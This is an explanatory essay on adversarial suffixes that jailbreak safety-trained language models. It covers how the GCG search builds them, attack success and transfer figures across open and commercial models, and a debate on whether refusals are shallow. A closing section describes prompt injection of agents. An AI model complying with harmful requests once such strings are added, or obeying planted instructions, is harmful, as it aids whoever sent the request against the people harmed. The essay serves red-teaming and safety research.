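# Transferable adversarial suffixes and the depth of safety behaviour in language models

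## Nonsense strings, refusal and the question of depth

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text, usually nonsense to a human reader, that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A computer search finds the string, and the attacker appends it to the request. Some suffixes work on many requests besides those used in the search, which researchers call universality. Some also work on models not used in the search, which researchers call transfer. Researchers usually measure effectiveness by the attack success rate, which is the share of tested harmful requests that a model answers with the suffix in place.

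Adversarial suffixes are a security problem and also evidence in a dispute about what safety training does to a model. On the surface-mapping reading, a refusal that a few stray tokens can switch off was only a shallow pattern linking certain inputs to certain outputs, and did not express a value. On the input-quirk reading, suffixes exploit a general weakness of neural networks on strange inputs and reveal little about a model's values, much as falling for an optical illusion reveals little about a person's honesty.

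### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

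The probability of each token depends on all the text before it, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. Few texts begin with cheerful agreement and then turn into a refusal.

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has no particular tendency to help or to refuse. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, notes that a base model may respond to a factual question by repeating it, and to the title of a dangerous manual by writing the manual.

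Two further stages turn this into a chatbot. The first is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers; for a dangerous request, the good answer can be a polite refusal. The second is preference optimisation, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers collect prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, sample several answers to each and ask human raters which they prefer. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. This procedure rewards outputs without writing any rule into the model. Any internal arrangement that produces the rewarded outputs will do, which is why people can disagree about what the model has learned.

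The chatbot application also wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed layout of marker tokens that show where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that an attacker controls the words inside the user's message but not the markers, so the attacker can't choose the last tokens before the model starts to write.

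*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. With an adversarial suffix, P′ is P with a string added to the end. The attackers in the study had black-box access, meaning they could chat with the model but could not see its parameters or training data. An attacker with white-box access has the parameters and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Suffix searches typically run on models whose parameters anyone can download. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The New York Times, 2026) describes another option for people with that much access, a method called Heretic that strips the guardrails from such a model with very little effort.

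### From adversarial images to chat models

The history starts with image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that classifiers with good test scores misclassified altered pictures that a person could not tell from the originals. To explain how a network that generalises well could fail this way, they suggested that such pictures are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, like the rational numbers, so that one lies near virtually every ordinary picture. They said they did not know how often these pictures occur.

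Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour. A linear function adds up its inputs, so thousands of pixel changes too small to see produce a large change in the output when they all push it the same way. They thought this also explained why adversarial images carry over between networks with different architectures and training sets.

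Text is harder to attack because words cannot be altered by small amounts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace and colleagues (2019) searched instead for triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. A single word in front of a negative passage could make a sentiment classifier label it positive. The search chooses replacement tokens using gradients, which indicate how the model's error would change if a token's numerical representation shifted. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the gibberish to this procedure, which updates each token separately without keeping the phrase coherent. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) adds that human readers easily spot such strings because they carry no meaning. The nonsense is partly a by-product of the search, so models may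 also be vulnerable to meaningful text.

In the first half of 2023 it was unclear whether adversarial strings would work on chat models with safety training. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, with thirty adversarial tokens each, and counted a success whenever a chosen toxic phrase appeared in the output. When the adversarial tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with neither chat nor safety training, 61% on a LLaMA model with no explicit safety tuning, and 8% on Vicuna, which had some. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna. The low rates on Vicuna could have been taken as evidence that safety training had made it robust.

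Carlini and colleagues tested that conclusion. They used brute force to find strings that made GPT-2 produce a particular rare output, then ran the two attacks to see if they could find any string with the same effect. A solution was certain to exist, yet ARCA found one in only 11% of cases, and in 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The attacks were too weak to show whether a model was robust. Gradient methods work better on images, because pixels vary almost continuously, and on models that accept both images and text, adversarial images produced the toxic output every time. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too. A month later, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) did so. It swaps one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, and most suffix research since then has built on it.

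### The argument in premises

Suppose a model declines to explain how to hurt someone, and then explains it when the same request arrives with a tail of gibberish. The inference to "it never cared" can be set out like this:

1. A system that holds a value against helping with serious harm will not help merely because someone adds a string that gives no reason to help and leaves the request unchanged.
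2. An adversarial suffix gives the model no reason to help and leaves the request unchanged.
3. Safety-trained models help when someone adds an adversarial suffix.
4. Therefore safety-trained models do not hold that value.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 assumes that a value survives interference with the system that holds it. Discreet people may give away secrets under sedation, even though a sedative gives them no reason to talk, and we don't conclude that they never valued discretion. The premise is plausible for a system in normal working order, but part of the dispute is whether a suffix leaves a model in that state. Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that sedation impairs a person generally, while a model given a suffix can still provide fluent and competent help with exactly what it had refused.

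The problem with premise 2 is that "no reason" describes the string as a human reads it, whereas every token affects what the model computes. The string may affect the model as an instruction would, in which case it only looks like nonsense and the attack resembles an ordinary jailbreak in a foreign language. Or the string may change how the model interprets the request, so that the model no longer classifies it as harmful.

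Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and the support for it depends a lot on what counts as helping. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response, whether or not it was accurate. Carlini and colleagues used a cruder word-matching test, under which one Vicuna response counted as a success although it was an insult followed immediately by an assurance that it was joking.

There is also an unstated assumption that the model is the kind of thing that either holds a value or doesn't. Some people deny this. One commenter on the forum essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argued that a language model simulates many characters, that alignment belongs to a character, and that some jailbreaks merely replace the helpful assistant with another character. Andreoletti replied that what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe, and that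 training had evidently failed to make the assistant character dominant against realistic attacks. That seems right about safety, but it leaves open whether the assistant has values while it is the character answering.

### Who holds which reading

The same essay makes a similar argument, starting from jailbreaks in general. A model that has read the internet can tell that a nerve-agent recipe is harmful. No rater ever rewarded one, and companies have every incentive to stop such answers. Yet people have got models to answer harmful requests by translating them into Zulu, putting them in the past tense or embedding them in a data file. The essay concludes that models probably understood the rule but learned narrow proxies for it, which produce refusals only on inputs like those in training. A footnote rejects the idea that this is merely a robustness failure, because the models seem to know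 the rule and break it anyway. That argument depends heavily on whether a model still recognises harm when it complies.

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* that alignment "achieves only superficial compliance". They write that harmful knowledge from pretraining persists beneath it and resurfaces when an attacker moves the input away from the training distribution.

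Millière gives the fullest philosophical defence. He argues that preference training gives a model dispositions to respond to particular kinds of prompt, but not the ability to weigh one norm against another. When a prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness, for instance by requesting a hateful argument as practice for a school debate, the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. He grants that people fall for similar tricks, but they can also stop and consider which obligation matters more. He tested DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and found cases where its reasoning included a safety concern but it complied anyway.

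His views fit awkwardly with the argument from suffixes, though. He frames alignment in terms of behaviour to avoid taking a stance on what it would mean for a model to have moral values. He also gives nonsense strings little weight, because a dedicated classifier can easily detect them, and worries instead about attacks in ordinary language. One commenter on the jailbreaking essay argued that a model taken in by a sob story may be aligned and merely gullible, since helping might be right if the story were true. Suffixes add to the surface-mapping case because this defence does not apply to gibberish, which contains no story to believe.

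The input-quirk reading starts from the fact that adversarial inputs also fool networks that nobody describes as having values. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points to image models, which are vulnerable to examples that would not fool a human but can still be reliable enough for real use, including on pictures unlike their training data. He argues that safety depends on how an AI behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He also argues that if strange failures outside the training distribution count against alignment, good behaviour outside it should count in favour, and models do refuse many harmful requests that they never saw in training.

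Comparing models with people may also be unfair, because a white-box attacker can use gradients to try string after string against a frozen copy of the model, and nobody has ever been able to do that to a person. Another commenter on the jailbreaking essay remarked that humans certainly have adversarial inputs too, and that in cryptography the correct password is one. On this view, some such inputs always exist, so the useful question is how hard they are to find.

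The weakness in Carlsmith's comparison is that nobody is trying to fool a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, whereas attackers deliberately give a chatbot the inputs on which it fails. Transfer between models is a further difficulty. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes, about images, that separate hastily written programs are unlikely to share the same bug, so a quirk that recurs across models needs a common cause.

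Other positions don't fit neatly on either side. The essay *Reasons not to trust AI* treats adversarial inputs as a primary sign that AIs have "alien concepts", sensitive to features of the data that people find incoherent or cannot perceive. A model might then hold something like a value, but in terms that match ours only in familiar situations. In remarks that Willison (2024) posted, Nicholas Carlini said it was relatively easy to make a model look aligned, which sounds like the surface-mapping reading. He then compared the problem with the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to defend image classifiers, which sounds like the other reading.

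Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reject the inference on different grounds. Their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) says that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", because a user who steers a model with a crafted prompt is controlling it and the model is not escaping. Sam Marks, commenting on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, said that he did not really understand the point. Another commenter defended it by noting that the AI does not jailbreak itself. This defence addresses the fear that a model will escape human control, but it does not show that the model holds the value its developer meant to instil. If anything, it suggests a tool that serves whoever prompted it last. Commenters on *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* disagreed over much the same point. One suggested that a jailbroken model is misaligned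 relative to its maker but not to its user, and another that the word "misaligned" doesn't apply to a thing without agency.

### Three senses of depth

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "shallow", which people apply to quite different properties.

Output depth is how far into an answer, in tokens, safety training still changes what the model would say. Millière cites evidence that RLHF mainly alters the first few tokens. The direct test is prefilling, in which an experimenter fixes the first words of the answer and lets the model continue. If the model continues with harmful content, safety training did not change its behaviour that far into the answer.

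Depth in the model's internal processing concerns where refusal happens in the computation. Refusal might use the same machinery the model uses to understand a request, or it might depend on a small, separable component that someone could switch off without changing anything else. Millière leans towards the separable picture, citing work that found fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal transformation to what the model learned in pretraining, and other work where a few malicious training examples, or even benign ones, brought harmful behaviour back.

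Wei and colleagues are mainly concerned with the breadth of a disposition, meaning the range of situations across which it holds. They describe mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model acquires abilities in areas where it was never taught to refuse. GPT-4 could read requests in Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and answered harmful ones that it refused in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the cause as overfitting to patterns seen in training. Wei and colleagues also identify competing objectives, where an attacker creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and continue text and its training to refuse. GPT-4 answered harmful requests when asked to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, but not when asked to begin with "Hello!"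 Using both ideas, they built attacks that succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they tried on the leading models of 2023, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests.

A suffix plausibly combines the two mechanisms, since it is unlike anything in safety training and the search selects it for making the model begin its response by agreeing.

Breadth, output depth and internal depth can vary independently. A model might keep steering away from harm hundreds of tokens into an answer, but only in English. Refusal might depend on one small internal component and still cover nearly every situation. A successful suffix directly shows a gap in breadth, but any conclusion about output depth or internal depth needs evidence of how the suffix works.

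### Where the two readings predict different results

Both readings predict a high attack success rate, so observing one doesn't help us choose between them. They differ in what they lead us to expect for the observations below, though these expectations are tendencies more than strict consequences.

| Observation | Expected if refusal is a surface mapping | Expected if suffixes exploit an input quirk |
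|---|---|---|
| Transfer between models | Strongest where models learned to refuse from similar safety data | Strongest where models share architecture, tokens or pretraining data, whatever their safety training |
| Effect inside the model | The suffix suppresses a narrow refusal signal and leaves other processing intact | The suffix disturbs the processing of the whole prompt |
| Prefilling with ordinary words | Works about as well as a suffix | Works much less well, since the model meets nothing strange |
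| Recognition of harm | The model still registers harm while it complies | The model no longer registers harm |
| Nonsense aimed at harmless behaviour | Refusal gives way more easily than other trained behaviour | Other trained behaviour gives way just as easily |
| Defences | Blocking strange strings leaves readable attacks effective | Blocking strange strings removes most of the problem |

Prefilling is a particularly clean test because it keeps the agreeing start of the response but removes the gibberish suffix. If the model still fails to refuse, the strangeness of the suffix was not essential to the failure.

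Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found that steering a model to harmful text with gibberish is no harder than steering it to benign text. They take this to suggest a lack of alignment on out-of-distribution prompts, and they have a point, because a value against causing harm should have made the harmful text harder to reach. An advocate of the input-quirk reading would instead attribute the result to a general weakness. Separating the two readings requires an experiment that tests whether gibberish dislodges some other trained behaviour as easily as it dislodges refusal.

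## How suffixes are found and how far they transfer

Most of the evidence about adversarial suffixes comes from strings produced by one search method, GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and reported that its strings also worked on commercial chatbots that were not used in the search. Later researchers have confirmed some of these findings and disputed the rest.

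### What GCG searches for

GCG does not search for harmful answers as such. It searches for a string that makes a model likely to open its answer by agreeing and repeating the request, with something like "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. Write *r* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *t* for this target opening. The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

L(s) = −log p(t | r + s)

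Here r + s is the request followed by the suffix, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole opening. The loss is zero when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less likely. It depends only on the opening, not on the text that follows. Zou and colleagues relied on a model's tendency to continue complying once it has begun to agree, which a later section examines.

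The search targets a reply that opens by repeating the request. If the target were only "Sure", the search could succeed by finding a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ different strings of ten tokens, far too many to try. GCG therefore starts from an arbitrary string and improves it in rounds:

1. It uses gradients to predict the loss after each possible replacement, and shortlists the most promising tokens for each position in the suffix.
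2. It draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlists and runs the model on each one to find the true loss.
3. It keeps the swap with the lowest true loss and starts the next round from the new string.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A kitchen assistant has learned not to suggest desserts before dinner. The request is "Suggest a dessert", the target opening is "Sure, here", and the current suffix consists of the three tokens "lamp blue seven". With that suffix the model gives the opening a probability of 0.01, so the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. The search samples three swaps:

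| Suffix after the swap | Loss predicted by the gradient | True probability of the opening | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| river blue seven | 3.20 | 0.008 | 4.83 |
| lamp menu seven | 3.90 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| lamp blue comma | 3.60 | 0.020 | 3.91 |

The swap that the gradient ranked best raises the loss, so GCG keeps "lamp menu seven" instead. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one, so GCG uses gradients only to choose which swaps to try.

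To find a suffix that works on many requests, the search adds up the losses. Suppose the same string must also get the assistant to suggest an ice cream, and that for this second request the current suffix has a loss of 4.20, "lamp menu seven" 5.60 and "lamp blue comma" 3.90. The totals are 8.81, 9.11 and 7.81, so the search now prefers "lamp blue comma", which helps a little with both requests. The sum can run over several models *m* as well as several requests *i*:

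L(s) = Σₘ Σᵢ −log pₘ(tᵢ | rᵢ + s)

Summing the search objective over several requests and models favours strings that exploit whatever those requests and models have in common. Because the search optimises for success on these, the interesting results are on requests and models outside the sum.

Gradients matter less than GCG's name suggests. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, found that a simple search without gradients succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2, against 45% for GCG with the same amount of computation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, replaced GCG's gradients with random proposals in a related task and did at least as well. Both searches still read the model's output probabilities and try enormous numbers of strings. The comparison with people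 is therefore unfair more because the search gets unlimited attempts against a target that doesn't change or retain any memory of earlier attempts than because it has access to gradients.

### Strings that are not quite nonsense

Some of the suffixes contain recognisable instructions. Zou and colleagues describe one with a nearly grammatical request to restate the first sentence beginning with "Sure", which is roughly the search's objective in English. The search found it by following noisy gradients from an arbitrary starting point. Other suffixes have much less structure.

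Models also respond to the meaning of words that happen to appear in an adversarial string. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) includes answers from Google's Gemma-7B-Chat to requests with a string containing the words "Yoda" and "alphabetically". One answer was in Yoda's style of speech, and another was a list in alphabetical order.

In these cases, part of what looks like noise in the suffix is an instruction about how to answer, and the model follows it. But an instruction to use alphabetical order is no reason to think that a dangerous request has become acceptable. The premise that a suffix gives the model no reason to help is therefore true if a "reason" must bear on whether to help, but not if it can be anything the model can interpret.

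### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, their benchmark, which includes 500 harmful instructions. For each of two open models, they optimised one suffix on 25 instructions and then attached it to 100 others. The attack succeeded on 98% of the new instructions with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with much more safety training.

An earlier search method, AutoPrompt, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2. It differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position each round and tries swaps only there. Anyone relying on AutoPrompt would have greatly overestimated Llama-2's robustness. The weak attacks of early 2023 made the same mistake easy to make.

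On Llama-2, the shared suffix also did better than suffixes each built for a single instruction, which worked in 56% of cases. The shared suffix evidently acted on something that was not specific to a topic. This could be a shallow refusal pattern common to all topics, but the result fits a general disturbance of the model equally well, so universality alone does little to settle the dispute.

Suffixes also differ in how many instructions they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each for a single instruction, and tested them on 741 instructions. Most worked on at least 2% of the instructions, but they varied widely above that, and a suffix that works on nearly every instruction is unusually strong.

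For the transfer experiment, Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of fine-tuned open models. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 new instructions. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
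| The instruction alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The instruction and a request to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix from Vicuna (the better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any success among the available strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

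People usually quote the bottom row, which counts an instruction as a success if any of four strings worked (the three suffixes and the string made by joining them). For PaLM-2, the researchers also sampled eight answers per string and counted a success if any answer complied, so each instruction had up to 32 chances to succeed. The rates for a single suffix, mostly between 29% and 47% outside the Claude models, better describe how often one string works.

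The paper's headline success rates are inconsistent. The running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two. The differences don't affect the conclusion, because even one suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from about 2% to between a third and a half. Asking the model to begin its reply by agreeing did not have nearly as large an effect.

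Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 instructions. Zou and colleagues got it to comply in one further case by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms. For GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each instruction on which the suffixes had failed, and nearly all of those attacks then succeeded. These results show that the remaining refusals were fragile, but they are weaker evidence about suffixes because they also depended on human ingenuity.

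### A test on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested suffixes on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. They repeated the search with the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, making three suffixes for each combination. Some suffixes worked on Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but on average the suffixes had no effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-β. Many readers had taken the 2023 results to mean that a string found on one model would work on nearly any other.

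Those last three models had undergone preference optimisation for safety, either through RLHF or through direct preference optimisation, a simpler procedure that trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. Meade and colleagues contrast them with models that learned to refuse only from example answers. OpenChat-3.5-7B is an exception, since it belongs to the second group but also resisted.

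Meade and colleagues measured success in ways that give lower numbers than the earlier measurements. Zou and colleagues had counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while Meade and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a classifier that judges whether the content is harmful. In one of their examples, a model agreed to help with shoplifting but then gave tips on how to avoid theft. A search for refusal phrases could easily count that as a successful attack.

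They also reported the change in the attack success rate instead of the rate itself, and recorded any negative change as zero. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests without a suffix and 30% with one, the change is 20 points. This matters for models that often comply without a suffix, but much less for the 2023 figures for commercial models. Subtracting the no-attack rate lowers GPT-3.5's figure only from 86.6% to 84.8 points.

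The choice of models probably matters more than the metric. The 2023 suffixes worked on several open models that had little safety training. One of them, Pythia-12B, answered nearly everything when simply asked to begin with "Sure, here's". Meade and colleagues do not think their findings contradict the earlier ones. Using the refusal-phrase check, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4.

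They also repeated the experiments on the source models, and the results varied a good deal between runs. With the earlier measure, their best suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 60% of new instructions and the average of three suffixes was 38%, compared with the 84% that Zou and colleagues had reported. On Vicuna-7B the best was 93% and the average 76%. They attribute the gap to the random choice of training instructions. Whatever the cause, one good suffix doesn't show how well the search usually works.

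Next they ran the search directly on the preference-optimised models, and still found no reliable transfer to other models. Suffixes did not transfer even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. This is surprising because the two models share an architecture, a vocabulary and a developer, and under either interpretation suffixes should transfer easily between them.

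But the suffixes may have had little effect to transfer. Those optimised on the 13B model raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four points on average. When the search targeted both model sizes together, two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from either model. Suffixes that fail on the model they were optimised for are weak evidence of how similar two models are.

### Same refusals, different robustness

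In the study's most informative comparison, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base model of Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversations containing the chat model's own answers. The resulting copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests on average across five safety benchmarks, compared with none for the original. Yet GCG found effective suffixes for the copy within the first few steps, while the original took much longer and was harder to break.

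These two models have the same architecture, vocabulary and pretraining, and they refuse nearly the same ordinary requests. They differ mainly in how they learned to refuse, and that greatly changed the effect of suffixes. A weakness of neural networks on strange inputs, unrelated to safety training, would not by itself predict this. The surface-mapping reading fits the copy rather well, since the copy seems to have learned when to refuse without acquiring whatever made the original's refusals more stable.

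Meta's longer training may have made the chat model steadier on odd inputs generally, not only in its refusals, which would fit the input-quirk reading. Testing this would require using nonsense strings to try to change some harmless behaviour in both models. The comparison does show that two models can get the same score on a test of ordinary harmful requests but differ greatly in how easily a string can stop them refusing.

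### Whether preference-optimised models are robust

Meade and colleagues call preference-optimised models "extremely hard to jailbreak", though they do not claim that no suffix exists. Later searches have succeeded more often than that description suggests. Nurlanov and colleagues reached success rates of 90% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 93% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 44% and 9% for GCG on the same test. A classifier judged whether each full answer was harmful.

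Their 90% success rate was measured with up to 20 strings per request, but the extra tries explain little of the improvement. With equal computation, a single string succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 45% for GCG. Most of the gain came from checking which candidates actually produced harmful answers on the source model, instead of choosing the one with the lowest loss. A low loss only means the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and Llama-2 sometimes wrote "Sure" and then refused in the same sentence.

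Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, attacked Llama-2-13B-Chat with strings derived from Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and the newer Llama-3.1. They obtained harmful answers to 96% of requests when any success in 100 tries counted, and to 5% with one try. Meade and colleagues could not transfer suffixes to Llama-2-13B-Chat even from the smaller Llama-2 chat model.

Those two numbers are less far apart than they look. If each string independently has a probability *p* of working on a request, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

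1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.05, this gives 72% for 25 tries and 99% for 100. Rajput and Subramanyam measured 73% and 96%. So a large supply of weak strings is enough to produce the high rate.

For security, the 96% is the relevant figure, because an attacker who can keep trying will usually get through. For describing the model's disposition, the 5% is at least as relevant, since the model refused 19 times out of 20 when given one of these strings. Preference optimisation seems to have made effective suffixes rarer and less reliable without eliminating them. The near-zero results of 2024 were partly due to the limits of GCG.

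### Why strings transferred to ChatGPT

Zou and colleagues suggested that their attack had high success on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This makes Vicuna in some sense a distilled version of ChatGPT, meaning a smaller model taught to imitate a larger one. In image research, adversarial examples transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. If this explanation is right, the low success rate on Claude 2 might mean only that nobody had attacked a distilled copy of Claude.

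If the explanation is right, it somewhat favours the surface-mapping reading, because Vicuna would have learned ChatGPT's way of refusing. But distillation copies much more than refusals, so the transfer might depend on some other shared feature.

Zou and colleagues proposed testing the idea by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. They report that suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better, on average, to a group of closed models than suffixes from other sources. This result doesn't settle the matter, because the idea predicts better transfer to Claude in particular and the average covers several companies' models.

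Nurlanov and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they compared individual source models. Strings from Vicuna succeeded on 51% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 71% for strings from Alibaba's Qwen-7B and 68% for those from Llama-2. Vicuna, the copy of ChatGPT, was therefore no better a source than the other two models, and apparently a worse one. The percentages fit a test of only 41 requests, so the gap between Vicuna and Qwen would be eight requests.

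The same data still show a hint of the expected pattern. Strings from Vicuna and Llama-3 did equally well on GPT-3.5, but on Google's Gemini Pro the Vicuna strings worked on only 5% of requests and the Llama-3 strings on 22%. Vicuna was thus a comparatively good source for GPT-3.5, the model it had imitated. The Gemini Pro counts are again small, two requests against nine.

Meade and colleagues tried to transfer suffixes to Llama-2-7B-Chat from 21 sources, including their own copy of Llama-2, and almost nothing transferred from any of them. If imitation were enough to make suffixes transfer, that copy should have been an excellent source. Distillation may have helped in 2023, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer.

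### What else affects transfer

Longer searches do not always produce more transferable suffixes. In one search that Zou and colleagues tracked, success on closed models rose during the first half, as the loss fell sharply, and then declined while the loss kept falling slightly. They interpret the decline as overfitting to peculiarities of the source models.

Nurlanov and colleagues found a similar effect for length. Longer strings worked best on the Llama-2 model used in the search, while shorter ones transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The 2023 results are mixed, since joining three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 80% but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the input and responded with a request for clarification.

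Both findings suggest that a suffix exploits a weakness shared by many models as well as quirks of the model it was found on. A longer string or a longer search leaves more room to exploit the quirks. If so, strings that transfer are better evidence of what safety-trained models have in common than strings that don't, which are mainly evidence about one model.

Transfer between models doesn't seem to depend on a shared vocabulary. Zou and colleagues saw suffixes transfer to models that split the same text into different tokens. Nurlanov and colleagues found that searching for suffixes on several models with different vocabularies generally improved transfer to closed models.

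Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, produced 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. Some suffixes failed on the request for which they had been optimised but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. (They also looked for statistical predictors of transfer inside the models, which the next section covers.)

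Similarity in architecture or safety data does not explain this asymmetry by itself, because it should make transfer equally good in both directions. The likely reason is that Llama 3.2 is harder to break, so a suffix that succeeds there is often strong enough to break Qwen too. Transfer thus depends on how weak the target is as well as on how much it resembles the source.

A suffix can succeed more often on a target model than on the model it was made for. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG suffixes made for Llama-2 succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-2, 17% to GPT-4 and 15.5% to GPT-3.5. Some of the success on GPT-4 may not be due to the suffixes, since GPT-4 had answered 8% of the AdvBench instructions in 2023 without any attack.

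### Commercial models since 2023

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared attacks of this type by giving each one 15 tries at each of 100 harmful requests. They also tried each plain request 15 times. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered at least once.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 99 |
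| Llama-3 | 22 | 40 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |

Allowing repeated tries can raise any attack's measured success rate even if the attack itself does nothing, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. The middle column shows that GPT-3.5 answered more than half of these requests at least once with no attack. GCG suffixes still made a large difference on GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but they gained eight requests out of 100 on GPT-4o and did no better than asking plainly on Claude Sonnet 4.

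One related attack did much better on Claude Sonnet 4, with a 44% success rate. It places a suffix found by search inside a long template written by a person, so its success can't be attributed to the suffix alone.

Models that resisted GCG did not necessarily resist other attacks. Attacks that disguise a harmful request as part of another task, with a larger allowance of 36 tries, reached success rates of 98% on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. With the same allowance, the plain request reached only 8% and 6%. Developers may have made these models resistant to nonsense strings in particular, or GCG's strings may be too specific to the open models on which researchers find them.

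Rajput and Subramanyam had more success with GPT-4o, obtaining harmful answers to 45% of requests in 100 tries. Repeated tries alone probably don't explain that figure, because GPT-4o answered only 11% of Luo and Han's plain requests in 80 tries. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough. *SlotGCG* (2026) also reports strong transfer from Vicuna-7B to closed models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

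Hofer and colleagues tested newer models on a different task, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for a user. The instruction might tell the agent to send a message to someone else. The researchers placed GCG strings around the planted instruction and checked whether the agent carried it out. They optimised the strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested transfer only on cases where the attack had worked on that model at least once.

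| Target | Strings made for one task (%) | Strings made for many tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
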